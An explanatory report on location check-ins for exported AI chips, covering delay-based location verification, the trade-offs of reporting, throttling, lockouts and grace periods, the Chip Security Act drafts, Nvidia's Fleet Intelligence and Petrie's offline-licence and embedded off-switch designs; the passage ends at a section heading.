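# AI accelerators that miss location check-ins: lockout, throttling, reporting and grace periods

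## What is a location check-in, and what counts as a lapse?

A location check-in is a network exchange in which an AI accelerator, a chip used in data centers to train and run AI models, proves its identity and gives evidence of where it is. The servers that receive and judge check-ins are called a verification service, which the chip's maker or a government agency could run. Some Nvidia customers already run location-reporting software, and US lawmakers want exported chips to be verifiable. It is not yet settled what should happen to a chip when its check-ins stop. It could lock itself, slow down, keep running while the missed check-ins are reported, or keep running for a set time before anything else happens. These options differ in how much they deter evasion and how much outage risk they impose on data-center operators who have done nothing wrong.

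The tracking exists because of export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have found ways around the restrictions. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies the trade, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on. This is called diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user its export authorization does not allow. Nobody knows how much diversion there is. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000, using a model that extrapolates from known cases. Epoch AI, a research group, added up allegations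 of diverted or missing chips and reached the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s (an Nvidia data-center chip) by the end of 2025, a total it says is neither a lower nor an upper bound. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. In December 2026 he conceded to a Senate committee that smuggling happens, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes and enforces the controls, has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is meant to address that gap.

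### One check-in, step by step

The most promising design estimates a chip's location from signal delay. GPS would be more precise, but its signals often can't get through data-center walls, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a demonstration in which researchers faked them with about $200 of equipment. Delay is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip can't appear closer than it is, though it can appear farther away by responding late.

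A check-in starts when a landmark, a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge (essentially an unpredictable random number) and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with a secret key held inside it and sends the result back. This step is called attestation, meaning that the chip makes a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and, in fuller versions, its firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip's basic functions). The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives, and the verification service checks the signature against its record for that chip.

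If the number never changed, an operator could record one good reply and replay it indefinitely. Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer on the chip's behalf. A smuggler would not benefit from placing a relay near the landmark and forwarding the challenge to a chip in another country, because forwarding adds to the measured response time. A copy of the chip's signing key would help, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that somebody with physical access to a chip can potentially extract the key.

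Turning the delay into a distance takes one multiplication. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, so if T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds (half the round trip), the chip can be no farther from the landmark than

D = 200 × T kilometers.

IAPS gives an example based on real network measurements. A Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way time is 4.665 ms, so the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka. A circle of that radius around Osaka does not reach China, so the chip passes. If the company then resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka becomes 24.24 ms and the limit becomes 4,848 km, a circle that covers all of Japan and much of China.

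Both limits are loose, since Tokyo is only about 400 km from Osaka and Shanghai about 1,360 km. Detours, routers and congestion all add delay, which can only make the circle bigger. A quick reply therefore proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one is weak evidence of where the chip is. The 24.24 ms reading is consistent with a chip in Shanghai, but a chip in Tokyo on a bad line could produce the same reading.

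A smuggler can slow the replies until the circle also covers the authorized site, though AI Frontiers notes that an implausibly wide circle is itself suspicious. Speeding up the replies is harder. A private fiber line can remove detours, but a signal from Shanghai still needs about 6.8 ms to travel through 1,360 km of fiber, and the landmark can be set to require a shorter time.

The 933 km limit for the Tokyo chip assumes that the signal travels through glass fiber. Radio and laser links are faster, at close to 300 km per millisecond, and a cautious verifier might use that figure instead. The limit then grows to about 1,400 km, which is just enough to include Shanghai, so the honest chip fails. After some experimenting with real landmark times, IAPS guessed that the stricter figure would cause such failures quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases. The number of honest chips that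 fail their check-ins therefore depends partly on which signal speed the system's designers choose.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining distance estimates from several landmarks to narrow down where the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary version of this approach has already worked on H100s. Nvidia's own tracking software also uses network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

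### Wrong place, bad signature, no answer

A check-in succeeds when the verification service accepts both the chip's identity and its evidence of location. A chip has lapsed when its last successful check-in is older than the rules allow. For example, if the rules require a check-in every seven days, a chip that last succeeded eight days ago has lapsed, whatever the reason. Three different events can cause a lapse, and they are easily confused.

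One kind of lapse is a check-in that shows the wrong place. The reply is genuine, but its timing does not fit the authorized site. The strongest evidence is a fast reply to a landmark in a country where the chip is not allowed, because a short delay proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply to the home landmark is much weaker evidence, and IAPS notes that changes in a data center's connections or in internet routing can cause one.

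Another is a failed attestation, in which a reply arrives but the signature does not match the key on record, or the statement lists firmware that the service does not accept. Tampering would cause this, but so might a botched update or a mistake in the maker's records.

A chip can also lapse by not replying at all, which leaves an investigator with only the time of the last good check-in, rather than a wrong location or a bad signature to examine. IAPS reasonably counts chips that have stopped reporting among those behaving suspiciously, but there are common innocent explanations. A cut cable or a misconfigured firewall can separate a working chip from every landmark. If the verification service goes down, every chip that depends on it misses its check-in. Technicians also remove chips for repair or replacement. Avellar and Grunewald report a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year in one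 fleet of 1,056 data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI accelerator). Chips in a warehouse or on a ship have no network connection, and some operators keep a site off the internet for security. But somebody may also have diverted the chip and be blocking its traffic to hide its new location.

The verification service cannot distinguish these cases, and an in-person inspection does not always distinguish them either. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, who allegedly staged non-working replica servers, complete with serial-number stickers, in place of equipment already shipped to China. A replica cannot sign a challenge, but it looks like a real server with a dead network connection to an inspector who checks stickers.

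### What can follow a lapse

A lapse response is whatever the chip, its maker or a regulator does because of a lapse. Responses can be carried out in different places, and the place largely determines who can get around them.

In a hard lockout, the chip stops computing until it is authorized again. The lockout is hardest to bypass when the chip's own firmware enforces it, because the owner cannot easily change the firmware. Host software (the drivers and other programs on the server that holds the chip) could also enforce it, but whoever controls the server can replace that software. The verification service can withhold an offline licence, a signed message that lets a chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work without a live connection, but this only works if the chip needs the licence to run. People can also lock out a chip by cutting its power if they are let into the building.

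Throttling means the chip keeps working at reduced performance. It can be implemented in the same places as a lockout, and it has the same weakness when implemented in host software. IAPS mentions a version that cuts the bandwidth between chips until the owner shows that the use is legitimate.

A reporting-only system tells someone about the lapse but leaves the chip running as before. The verification service can do this by itself because it only has to detect a gap in its records, and people then follow up. Avellar and Grunewald would follow an anomaly with a video or on-site inspection. They describe their methods as ways to detect violations and leave enforcement to investigators. Host software can also send the reports. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, is a program that customers install, and it cannot disable a GPU, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows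 where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

A grace period is the time between a lapse and when the response takes effect, so it works only in combination with another response. The verification service or a person can easily track this time, but a chip cut off from the network needs its own clock that the owner cannot set back. IAPS identifies reliable on-chip timekeeping as a possible requirement for any lock that the chip itself enforces.

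Engineers say a system fails open if it keeps running when it cannot complete a check, and fails closed if it stops. An electric door that unlocks in a power cut, for example, fails open. A chip whose missed check-ins are only reported fails open, while one that locks out with no grace period fails closed. Throttling falls somewhere between the two, and a grace period before a lockout makes the chip fail open until the period ends and closed after that. A smuggler can unplug the network cable and keep computing on chips that fail open, whereas chips that fail closed will also stop for an honest operator whose cable breaks.

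### Most silent chips are probably innocent

How much that matters depends on what share of the chips that miss check-ins have been diverted. Suppose that 100,000 chips are subject to check-ins. In a given month, 1% miss them for innocent reasons, and another 0.1% are diverted and also miss them. (These rates are assumed, not measured.) Of the 1,100 chips that miss check-ins, 100 have been diverted and 1,000, or ten in eleven, have not.

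A missed check-in is still good evidence of diversion. A chip picked at random from this fleet has a 0.1% chance of being diverted, while one that has missed a check-in has about a 9% chance, some ninety times higher. That is ample reason to call the operator but a much weaker reason to switch the chip off, because immediately locking every chip that missed a check-in would stop ten undiverted chips for each diverted one.

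This result depends on the two rates, not on the size of the fleet. If only 0.1% of chips were silent for innocent reasons, the same as the share diverted, half of the silent chips would be diverted. The count excludes diverted chips that keep answering because someone has copied their keys or beaten the timing check.

Chips also tend to miss check-ins in groups. A severed line cuts off a whole building, and smugglers move anything from a handful of GPUs to shipments of 10,000, as Grunewald told Transformer. The thousand innocent chips might all be in one data center with connection problems. An investigator would then need to make only one call, whereas a hard lockout would stop the whole site.

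Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each worth $3 an hour. Losing the whole cluster would cost $30,000 an hour, or $720,000 a day, and losing a single chip would cost $72 a day. The $3 price is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and the totals scale with it, so at $6 an hour the same lost day would cost $1.44 million.

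## What does reporting alone do when a chip goes silent?

Reporting is the response to a missed check-in that is closest to what already exists. Nvidia runs a service that could detect when a chip stops checking in, and the Chip Security Act would let the government require companies to report such failures. Neither would stop the chip from computing, so the effect of reporting depends on who receives the report and how quickly they act on it.

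### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence started out as a maintenance tool. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional program that data-center operators could install to watch for overheating, power spikes and failing parts. The program reads data from GPUs but cannot change how they run, and Nvidia said in the same announcement that its GPUs have no kill switches. Nvidia released the free service for general use in May 2026.

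An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds GPUs. The agent streams readings to an Nvidia cloud service, where the operator can view them on a dashboard. Once a day, or on demand, the service also checks each GPU's integrity. For this check, the agent collects signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and another Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail.

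According to Nvidia's technical description, this signed check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can also monitor Hopper, the older generation that includes the H100, but a Hopper chip does not sign its readings, which come from a server the operator controls. A dishonest operator could therefore, in principle, invent readings for a Hopper GPU that has been removed from the building.

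On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out GPU computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and that Nvidia will also keep inspecting customer sites after delivery.

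Nvidia has not explained what happens if a provider's chips go silent. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties for providers that fail to comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not give a start date for the mandate or explain how it will verify locations during audits. Nvidia's overview of the software that operators use to query the service lists node health, alerts and inventory reports, but no consequence for a server that drops offline. A neocloud would not know from these sources whether a week of silence leads to an email, a site visit or a cancelled order.

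It is also unclear who would learn that a chip had gone silent. Operators can sign up for alerts by email or Slack, which is useful if a server has broken. But if the operator has sold the server to a smuggler, the alert goes to someone who already knows it is gone. Nvidia runs the cloud service, so it could presumably see the missed check-ins too, but it has not described any procedure for telling BIS.

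Reporting alone doesn't reveal chips that were never enrolled. If a neocloud buys 1,000 GPUs but installs the agent only on the servers that hold 900 of them, the other 100 never start reporting, so there is no missed check-in to notice. To find them, somebody has to compare the list of enrolled chips with the sales records, which is harder when the chips have passed through server makers and distributors.

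When chips stop reporting, Nvidia could withdraw the provider's partner status or refuse its new orders without touching the chips, but it has not said that it would. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a Malaysian hub, told Martin that it would adopt the tool if this helped its customers get approved for GPUs.

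### Reports under the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give reporting a legal basis, though how strong a basis depends on the version. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the original, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a much-revised version as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The full text is in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

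| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved mechanism, including audits |
| Rule on reporting to BIS | Mandatory | Optional |
| What triggers a report | "Credible information" of a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | Failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern |
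| Time to repair before reporting | None; reports are due "promptly" | "Reasonable time" |
| Disabling chips | Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | No direction to require a kill switch or geofencing |

For a silent chip, the most important change is in what triggers a report. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter had to report only if it had credible information pointing to a problem. A lost connection is not credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, so silence would not have triggered a report unless there were signs that someone had disabled the tracking on purpose. The 2026 wording requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* been diverted, which includes when a chip doesn't respond.

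The 2026 version, however, might never produce a reporting duty. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS, must write a final rule that "may include" one. The text also doesn't specify who would have to report. Commerce must ask the public which categories of people the duty should cover, so it could fall on the chip's maker, the exporter or the data center.

The 2026 text also covers a narrower range of reportable events in one respect, because it requires reports of diversion only to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce adds. If a Malaysian company with a license for its own data center resold its chips to an unapproved buyer in Thailand, the 2025 bill would have required a report as soon as the exporter learned of it. The 2026 text would not, unless Commerce had added Thailand to the list.

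Commerce also decides whether chips have to check in at all. In addition to pings from a landmark server, the June text allows periodic on-site audits, or periodic statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce can vary the choice by region and by company. A chip under an audit regime cannot miss a check-in, because none is expected between audits. Electronic location checks are one option among several, although in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, described the bill as implementing location verification.

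Audits could be the weakest option. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and an operator who knows when the auditors are coming has time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. The objection seems right, although nothing in the Act's text would stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

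The "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism works as a grace period before the report. The text leaves its length to the final rule, but it could make the reports much more useful. In the earlier example, 1,000 undiverted chips and 100 diverted ones missed check-ins in a month. If operators fixed 90% of the undiverted chips within the repair time (an assumption, like the other rates), the remaining reports would cover 100 undiverted chips and 100 diverted ones. Half of the reported chips would then be real diversions, compared with one in eleven if every missed check-in led to a report. However, smugglers would also have the repair time to act before a diverted chip was reported.

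It is less clear whether the repair time also applies when there is evidence of tampering. The clause lists tampering among the instances to report, after it sets out the repair time, which suggests that the delay might apply there too. Commerce should settle this in the rule, because someone caught opening a chip's casing does not need two weeks to look for a connection fault.

Two further provisions could shrink the requirement. The March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June the text instead called for verification consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report to Congress, so the department could limit what it had to require by recommending little. Commerce could also waive requirements it judged an undue burden on US competitiveness if it met several other conditions and gave Congress 30 days' notice with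 a quantitative justification.

### Does the bill forbid kill switches?

Under the June 2026 text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area.

This wording means that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require kill switches. It isn't a ban, which Congress could impose by writing that the Secretary "may not" require them.

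Other parts of the text give Commerce some discretion. Within two years of enactment, the department must assess possible improvements to the mechanisms, and it may then require those it finds appropriate. The assessment must include any method the department considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use. A lock that stops diverted chips from computing is arguably such a method. The text also does not direct Commerce to limit its existing enforcement powers under export law.

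The bill doesn't require kill switches, but whether it forbids them depends on how a court would interpret it. There is a reasonable argument that it does. Its first requirement is for mechanisms that verify whether a chip has been diverted, and a kill switch by itself doesn't verify anything. A chipmaker that challenged a kill-switch rule in court would also cite the clause as evidence that Congress did not want one, and a judge might agree.

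The clause also covers throttling, since slowing a chip down hinders its capability. It does not cover companies' voluntary choices, so Nvidia could add a lockout to its own chips without instruction from Commerce, although it has argued publicly against kill switches.

The 2025 bill came closer to requiring a lock. It had no clause about kill switches, and it would have made Commerce study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If Commerce found a suitable method, it would have had to require that method within two years. By June 2026 the drafters had removed these methods from the study and made requiring improvements optional.

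### Where the bill stands

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law, but it had a good chance of passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version in March. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its defense bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), to the full chamber in June. In July, sources expected the Chip Security Act to be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes backed by the senators in charge of the bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed its own defense bill, which Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) compared with the Senate committee's version.

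The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on November 11 that the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act and that the White House had not endorsed it. Support in Congress then grew amid a scandal over ties between Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company that US officials suspected of smuggling. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the Republican speaker of the House and his Democratic counterpart both backed adding chip restrictions to the final bill. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cited a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee also supported adding them to the bill.

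Lau and colleagues noted on December 1 that lawmakers were still circulating revised language, so the reporting and kill-switch clauses could change again. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. That estimate is not specific to the Chip Security Act. If Congress does not pass the act before the new session opens on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

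The industry's main technical objection has weakened somewhat. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor who has also proposed licensing schemes for chips, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster conceded that Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia now plans to make foreign neoclouds use a tool that it says verifies location, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible.

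Reports would not start soon even if the bill passed quickly. If the June text became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to send Congress its recommendations, until late September to propose rules, and until the end of that year to issue the final rule. It could take until the end of 2028 to finish its first assessment of improvements, and until the end of 2030 to require any of them. These are outer limits, and Rehman urges the public to press Commerce to move faster.

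### From a missed check-in to a penalty

Suppose the bill passes, Commerce chooses daily pings, the final rule requires reports, and a chip in Malaysia stops answering. The verification service detects this within about a day, and the operator then has the repair time to fix the connection. If that fails, the party responsible under the rule reports the failure to BIS, which can ask the exporter and the operator for an explanation. The June text also lets Commerce verify a chip's location by any method it considers appropriate and demand information from anyone involved in selling or guarding it.

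An inspector will probably have to visit the site eventually. Replica servers like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme could fool an inspector who only counts boxes. A better test is to reconnect a sample of the silent servers and have each chip sign a fresh challenge during the visit. A replica would fail, while an honest operator with a broken network would pass and could resume work.

If the chip is gone, the visit is only the first step, and the Megaspeed case shows how long the later steps can take. Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, report that Commerce agents spent months investigating the company until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. In late 2025, Commerce handed the case over to the Justice Department. A spokesman for Commerce defended its handling of the investigation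 as correct.

On November 23, 2026, about a year after the handover, Commerce placed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The Times had reported on Huang's relationship with the former Megaspeed executive less than four weeks earlier, and it is hard to know whether that publicity affected the timing. One case is weak evidence of how long investigations usually take, especially since this one did not start from a missed check-in. A report naming a chip, its last known site and the date it went silent would give agents a better starting point than a general suspicion about a company.

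The June text treats any violation as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which a willful offender can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, and the government can take away a company's right to export. US authorities can most easily impose these penalties on people and companies within their reach, such as Nvidia, a US server maker or an employee who lives in California, while a shell company in a third country can dissolve before anyone collects a fine.

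Reports also make it harder for a seller to claim ignorance. Huang told Congress that Nvidia never knowingly sold restricted chips to customers it expected to divert them. But export law treats willful avoidance as knowledge, as The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* points out. Gregory Allen, a technology analyst, recalled a 2025 conversation in which Nvidia's export-control executives admitted that they had not read news reports about smuggling tactics, according to NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026). An exporter can easily miss a news article, but it would have a much harder time claiming ignorance if it received a notice that 500 chips sold to one customer had stopped checking in and then shipped that customer 500 more.

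### A diverted chip keeps its full value

Reporting alone does not stop a chip from working. Once a server is running in Shanghai, its new owner can block the check-ins and keep using it for as long as the hardware lasts. At the assumed price of $3 an hour, a chip that runs continuously for a year provides about $26,000 worth of computing. At that rate, if investigators need a year to act on a report about 10,000 diverted chips, the buyer gets about $263 million worth of computing in the meantime, and an indictment would not switch the chips off.

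Defenders of reporting can reply that the seller matters more than the chip. A smuggling network needs someone who can buy chips legally, and reports help identify that person. If chips from the same distributor go silent at four different sites, the distributor should have to explain why, even if each site has a plausible excuse. BIS or Nvidia can then cut off the distributor's supply.

This reply became stronger in November 2026. A new BIS rule, effective November 19, requires licenses to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A buyer in one of those countries who wants more chips will usually need the US government's approval, and a record of unexplained silence is a good reason to refuse it. A neocloud that plans to expand for years has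 a lot to lose from such a refusal, unlike a shell company set up to make one large purchase.

Rough arithmetic shows how likely reporting must make a fine to deter a seller. Suppose a reseller buys servers for $1 million and can sell them in China for $1.5 million, a markup chosen for illustration. The profit is $500,000, and the maximum civil fine, at twice the value of the sale, is $3 million. The deal stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught and paying the full fine exceeds one in six. At a 5% chance, the expected fine is $150,000, so a seller who cares only about money goes ahead.

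Reporting deters by raising that chance, and could raise it considerably, because at present BIS may never learn that a chip has moved. But a report that nobody follows up adds nothing, and a seller who can disappear before paying the fine can ignore the calculation. For individuals whom US authorities can arrest, prison is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

Penalties alone do not seem to have deterred enough smuggling so far. Allen told NPR that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China, some of them going to military AI research organizations. But check-ins were not mandatory, so this shows how well severe penalties work when detection is poor. Nobody has yet tried combining severe penalties with prompt reports of silent chips.

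Location reports also can't detect Chinese companies that get around the controls by renting computing power instead of smuggling chips. A company can rent from a data center in Malaysia, where every chip checks in from the right place. The November rule tries to address this by requiring licenses for chips that go to data centers serving Chinese companies above a certain level of computing power, but a check-in can't show who the customer is.

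One clear advantage of reporting alone is that false alarms do little harm. If a cut cable stops a cluster of 10,000 compliant chips from checking in, the operator has to answer some questions and perhaps host an inspector, but its customers' work carries on. A regulator with enough staff can therefore investigate missed check-ins early and often.

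## How would a chip lock itself after missed check-ins?

A diverted chip keeps its value if its missed check-ins are only reported, but a lockout would take that value away. Designers have the chip hold an authorization that expires, and the chip stops computing unless a new one arrives in time. This works even if a smuggler unplugs the network cable, which would block a signal telling the chip to switch off. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the pedal that stops a train if the driver releases it.

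### Petrie's firmware design

The authorization is an offline licence. CNAS and the US research organization RAND both proposed such licences in January 2024. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) then proposed a minimal version that a firmware update could install.

Each licence in this design is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, and if the chip ticks 1.5 billion times a second (an assumed speed), that is enough for

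10^15 ÷ (1.5 × 10^9) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or about 7.7 days.

When the chip powers up, a security component checks that the maker signed the firmware (secure boot) and that the version is not older than the minimum allowed. Secure boot has to come first because the firmware enforces every later step, so anyone who could load different firmware could leave out the lock.

The firmware then looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence. It accepts one only if the ID matches the chip, the serial number is higher than that of any licence used before, the allowance is valid (not negative, for example) and the signature matches the regulator's public key. That key is stored in the firmware, so the maker's signature on the firmware also protects the key from alteration.

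If the licence passes, the firmware records the serial number so that the licence can't be reused, and adds its cycles to a meter. The chip then works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and checks for another licence. Owners could store several spares on the chip, in which case it loads the next one and continues. If there is no spare, the chip outputs an error message requesting more licences and does no computing until it gets one.

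The need to record used licences limits how quickly a chip can lock after it stops checking in. The safest place for this record is a set of microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses and a working life of five years needs licences that last at least 18 days on average. Restarts raise that minimum, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off.

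Petrie also describes a version without this record. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs that request. Old replies therefore can't be reused, but the owner has to be able to reach the regulator whenever a chip restarts.

### Tying renewal to a check-in

Petrie does not specify what a regulator should require before issuing a licence, but he mentions that the application could ask for the chip's location. A stricter regulator could require a successful check-in.

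Suppose each chip in a Malaysian data center has one licence running and one spare. Each week, the regulator signs a new licence for every chip that passes its check-in. Petrie would not let the chipmaker decide which chips get licences, because it might not want the bad publicity of refusing a customer. The chipmaker's existing servers could still deliver the licences, and software on the data center's servers could then load them without anyone typing in a code.

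If a chip fails its check-in or doesn't answer, the regulator doesn't issue a new licence. The chip stops once it has used up its current licence and its spare, which takes at most about 15 days of running time. The regulator does not need to know where the chip is or whether anyone has done anything wrong.

Some operators deliberately keep their chips off the internet. Petrie would let them collect the chips' IDs and apply for licences by email or through a web portal. A landmark server can't time a reply from an offline chip, so a regulator that required evidence of location would have to accept another kind, such as an inspection. Petrie suggests unannounced inspections in any case, after which the regulator could stop issuing licences for any missing chips.

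A smuggler has to switch a server off to move it, which erases the licence in use and leaves only the spare. At the assumed price of $3 an hour, the spare licence allows about $560 of computing per chip. For 10,000 diverted chips, that is about $5.6 million, compared with $263 million if the same chips ran for a year while investigators followed up a report. The lockout would remove about 98% of that value if nobody defeated it.

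Spare licences have to be limited for the same reason. An owner who saved up fifty of them could keep a chip running for a year after the regulator cut off the supply. Petrie proposes that, before issuing more licences, the regulator require attestation that the chip has used its old ones.

### Should the meter count work or days?

Check-in rules would probably count calendar days, but Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, which track how long the chip has been switched on. His later hardware design, described below, counts the operations the chip performs. A third option is an expiry date. The choice matters most for chips that are doing little or nothing.

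| | Meter counts operations | Meter counts clock cycles | Licence has an expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy chip | Allowance falls fastest | Allowance falls at the speed of the clock | Expires on the date |
| Idle chip, switched on | Allowance barely falls | Allowance falls, more slowly if the clock slows down | Expires on the date |
| Chip in storage, switched off | Loses any allowance in use; spares, if the design has them, stay valid | Same | All licences expire on the shelf |

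An expiry date most closely matches a rule such as "one check-in every seven days". It also stops a smuggler from storing a chip in January and using the rest of its licence in June, which a work meter would permit. But it can also lock chips that honest owners have in storage or transit. For example, a new accelerator shipped with a one-month licence would arrive locked after six weeks in transit.

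An expiry date, like a grace period enforced on the chip, requires a trustworthy clock. For an expiry date, the clock must also keep time while the chip has no power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components such designs may need. A work meter avoids this problem because the chip does no work while it is off.

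Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can already count them, and partly because a chip probably has several clocks whose readings it can compare to detect tampering. For a chip that runs continuously, counting cycles is nearly equivalent to counting days. A regulator worried about chips in warehouses could still meter cycles but allow fewer spares.

### Thousands of small locks

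The firmware design relies on a single check, so an attacker who bypasses it controls the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the lock through the chip's circuits instead. Each chip would contain thousands of "security blocks", small circuits that each perform a simple but necessary function, such as adding numbers or routing data within the chip. A block without authorization would not perform its function, and the chip's overall results would be wrong.

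Each block has its own usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a nonce (a single-use random number), which the chip sends to the authorizer, probably through the owner. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce and returns it. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit, adds to its allowance and then subtracts one for every operation it performs.

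The nonce prevents replay, because a licence issued for an earlier nonce does not match the current one. With 128-bit nonces, accidental repeats are not a practical concern. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, using two licences a day per block, would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new nonce matched any of the old ones would then be about 1 in 10^25.

Petrie argues that redundancy reverses the usual position in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. Here the attacker has to disable many blocks without breaking the useful circuits beside them. If an attacker could do this safely 99.9% of the time for a single block, the chance of safely disabling all 10,000 would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie also says that disabling a majority of the blocks might be enough. The chance of safely disabling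 5,001 would be about 1 in 150, so the attacker would still ruin roughly 150 expensive chips for each one unlocked.

The calculation holds only if every attempt succeeds or fails independently. A design mistake would appear in every copy of the block, making 10,000 locks no better than one. Petrie therefore recommends using several different block designs, including some that don't use cryptography.

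The extra circuits would take up little room. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie concedes that adding the blocks could complicate the chip's physical design, and that a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

The allowance returns to zero when the chip is powered off, so a smuggled chip would reach its buyer with none left. An honest operator who restarted a server during a network failure would also lose the allowance.

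### Which chips could get a lock, and does one exist?

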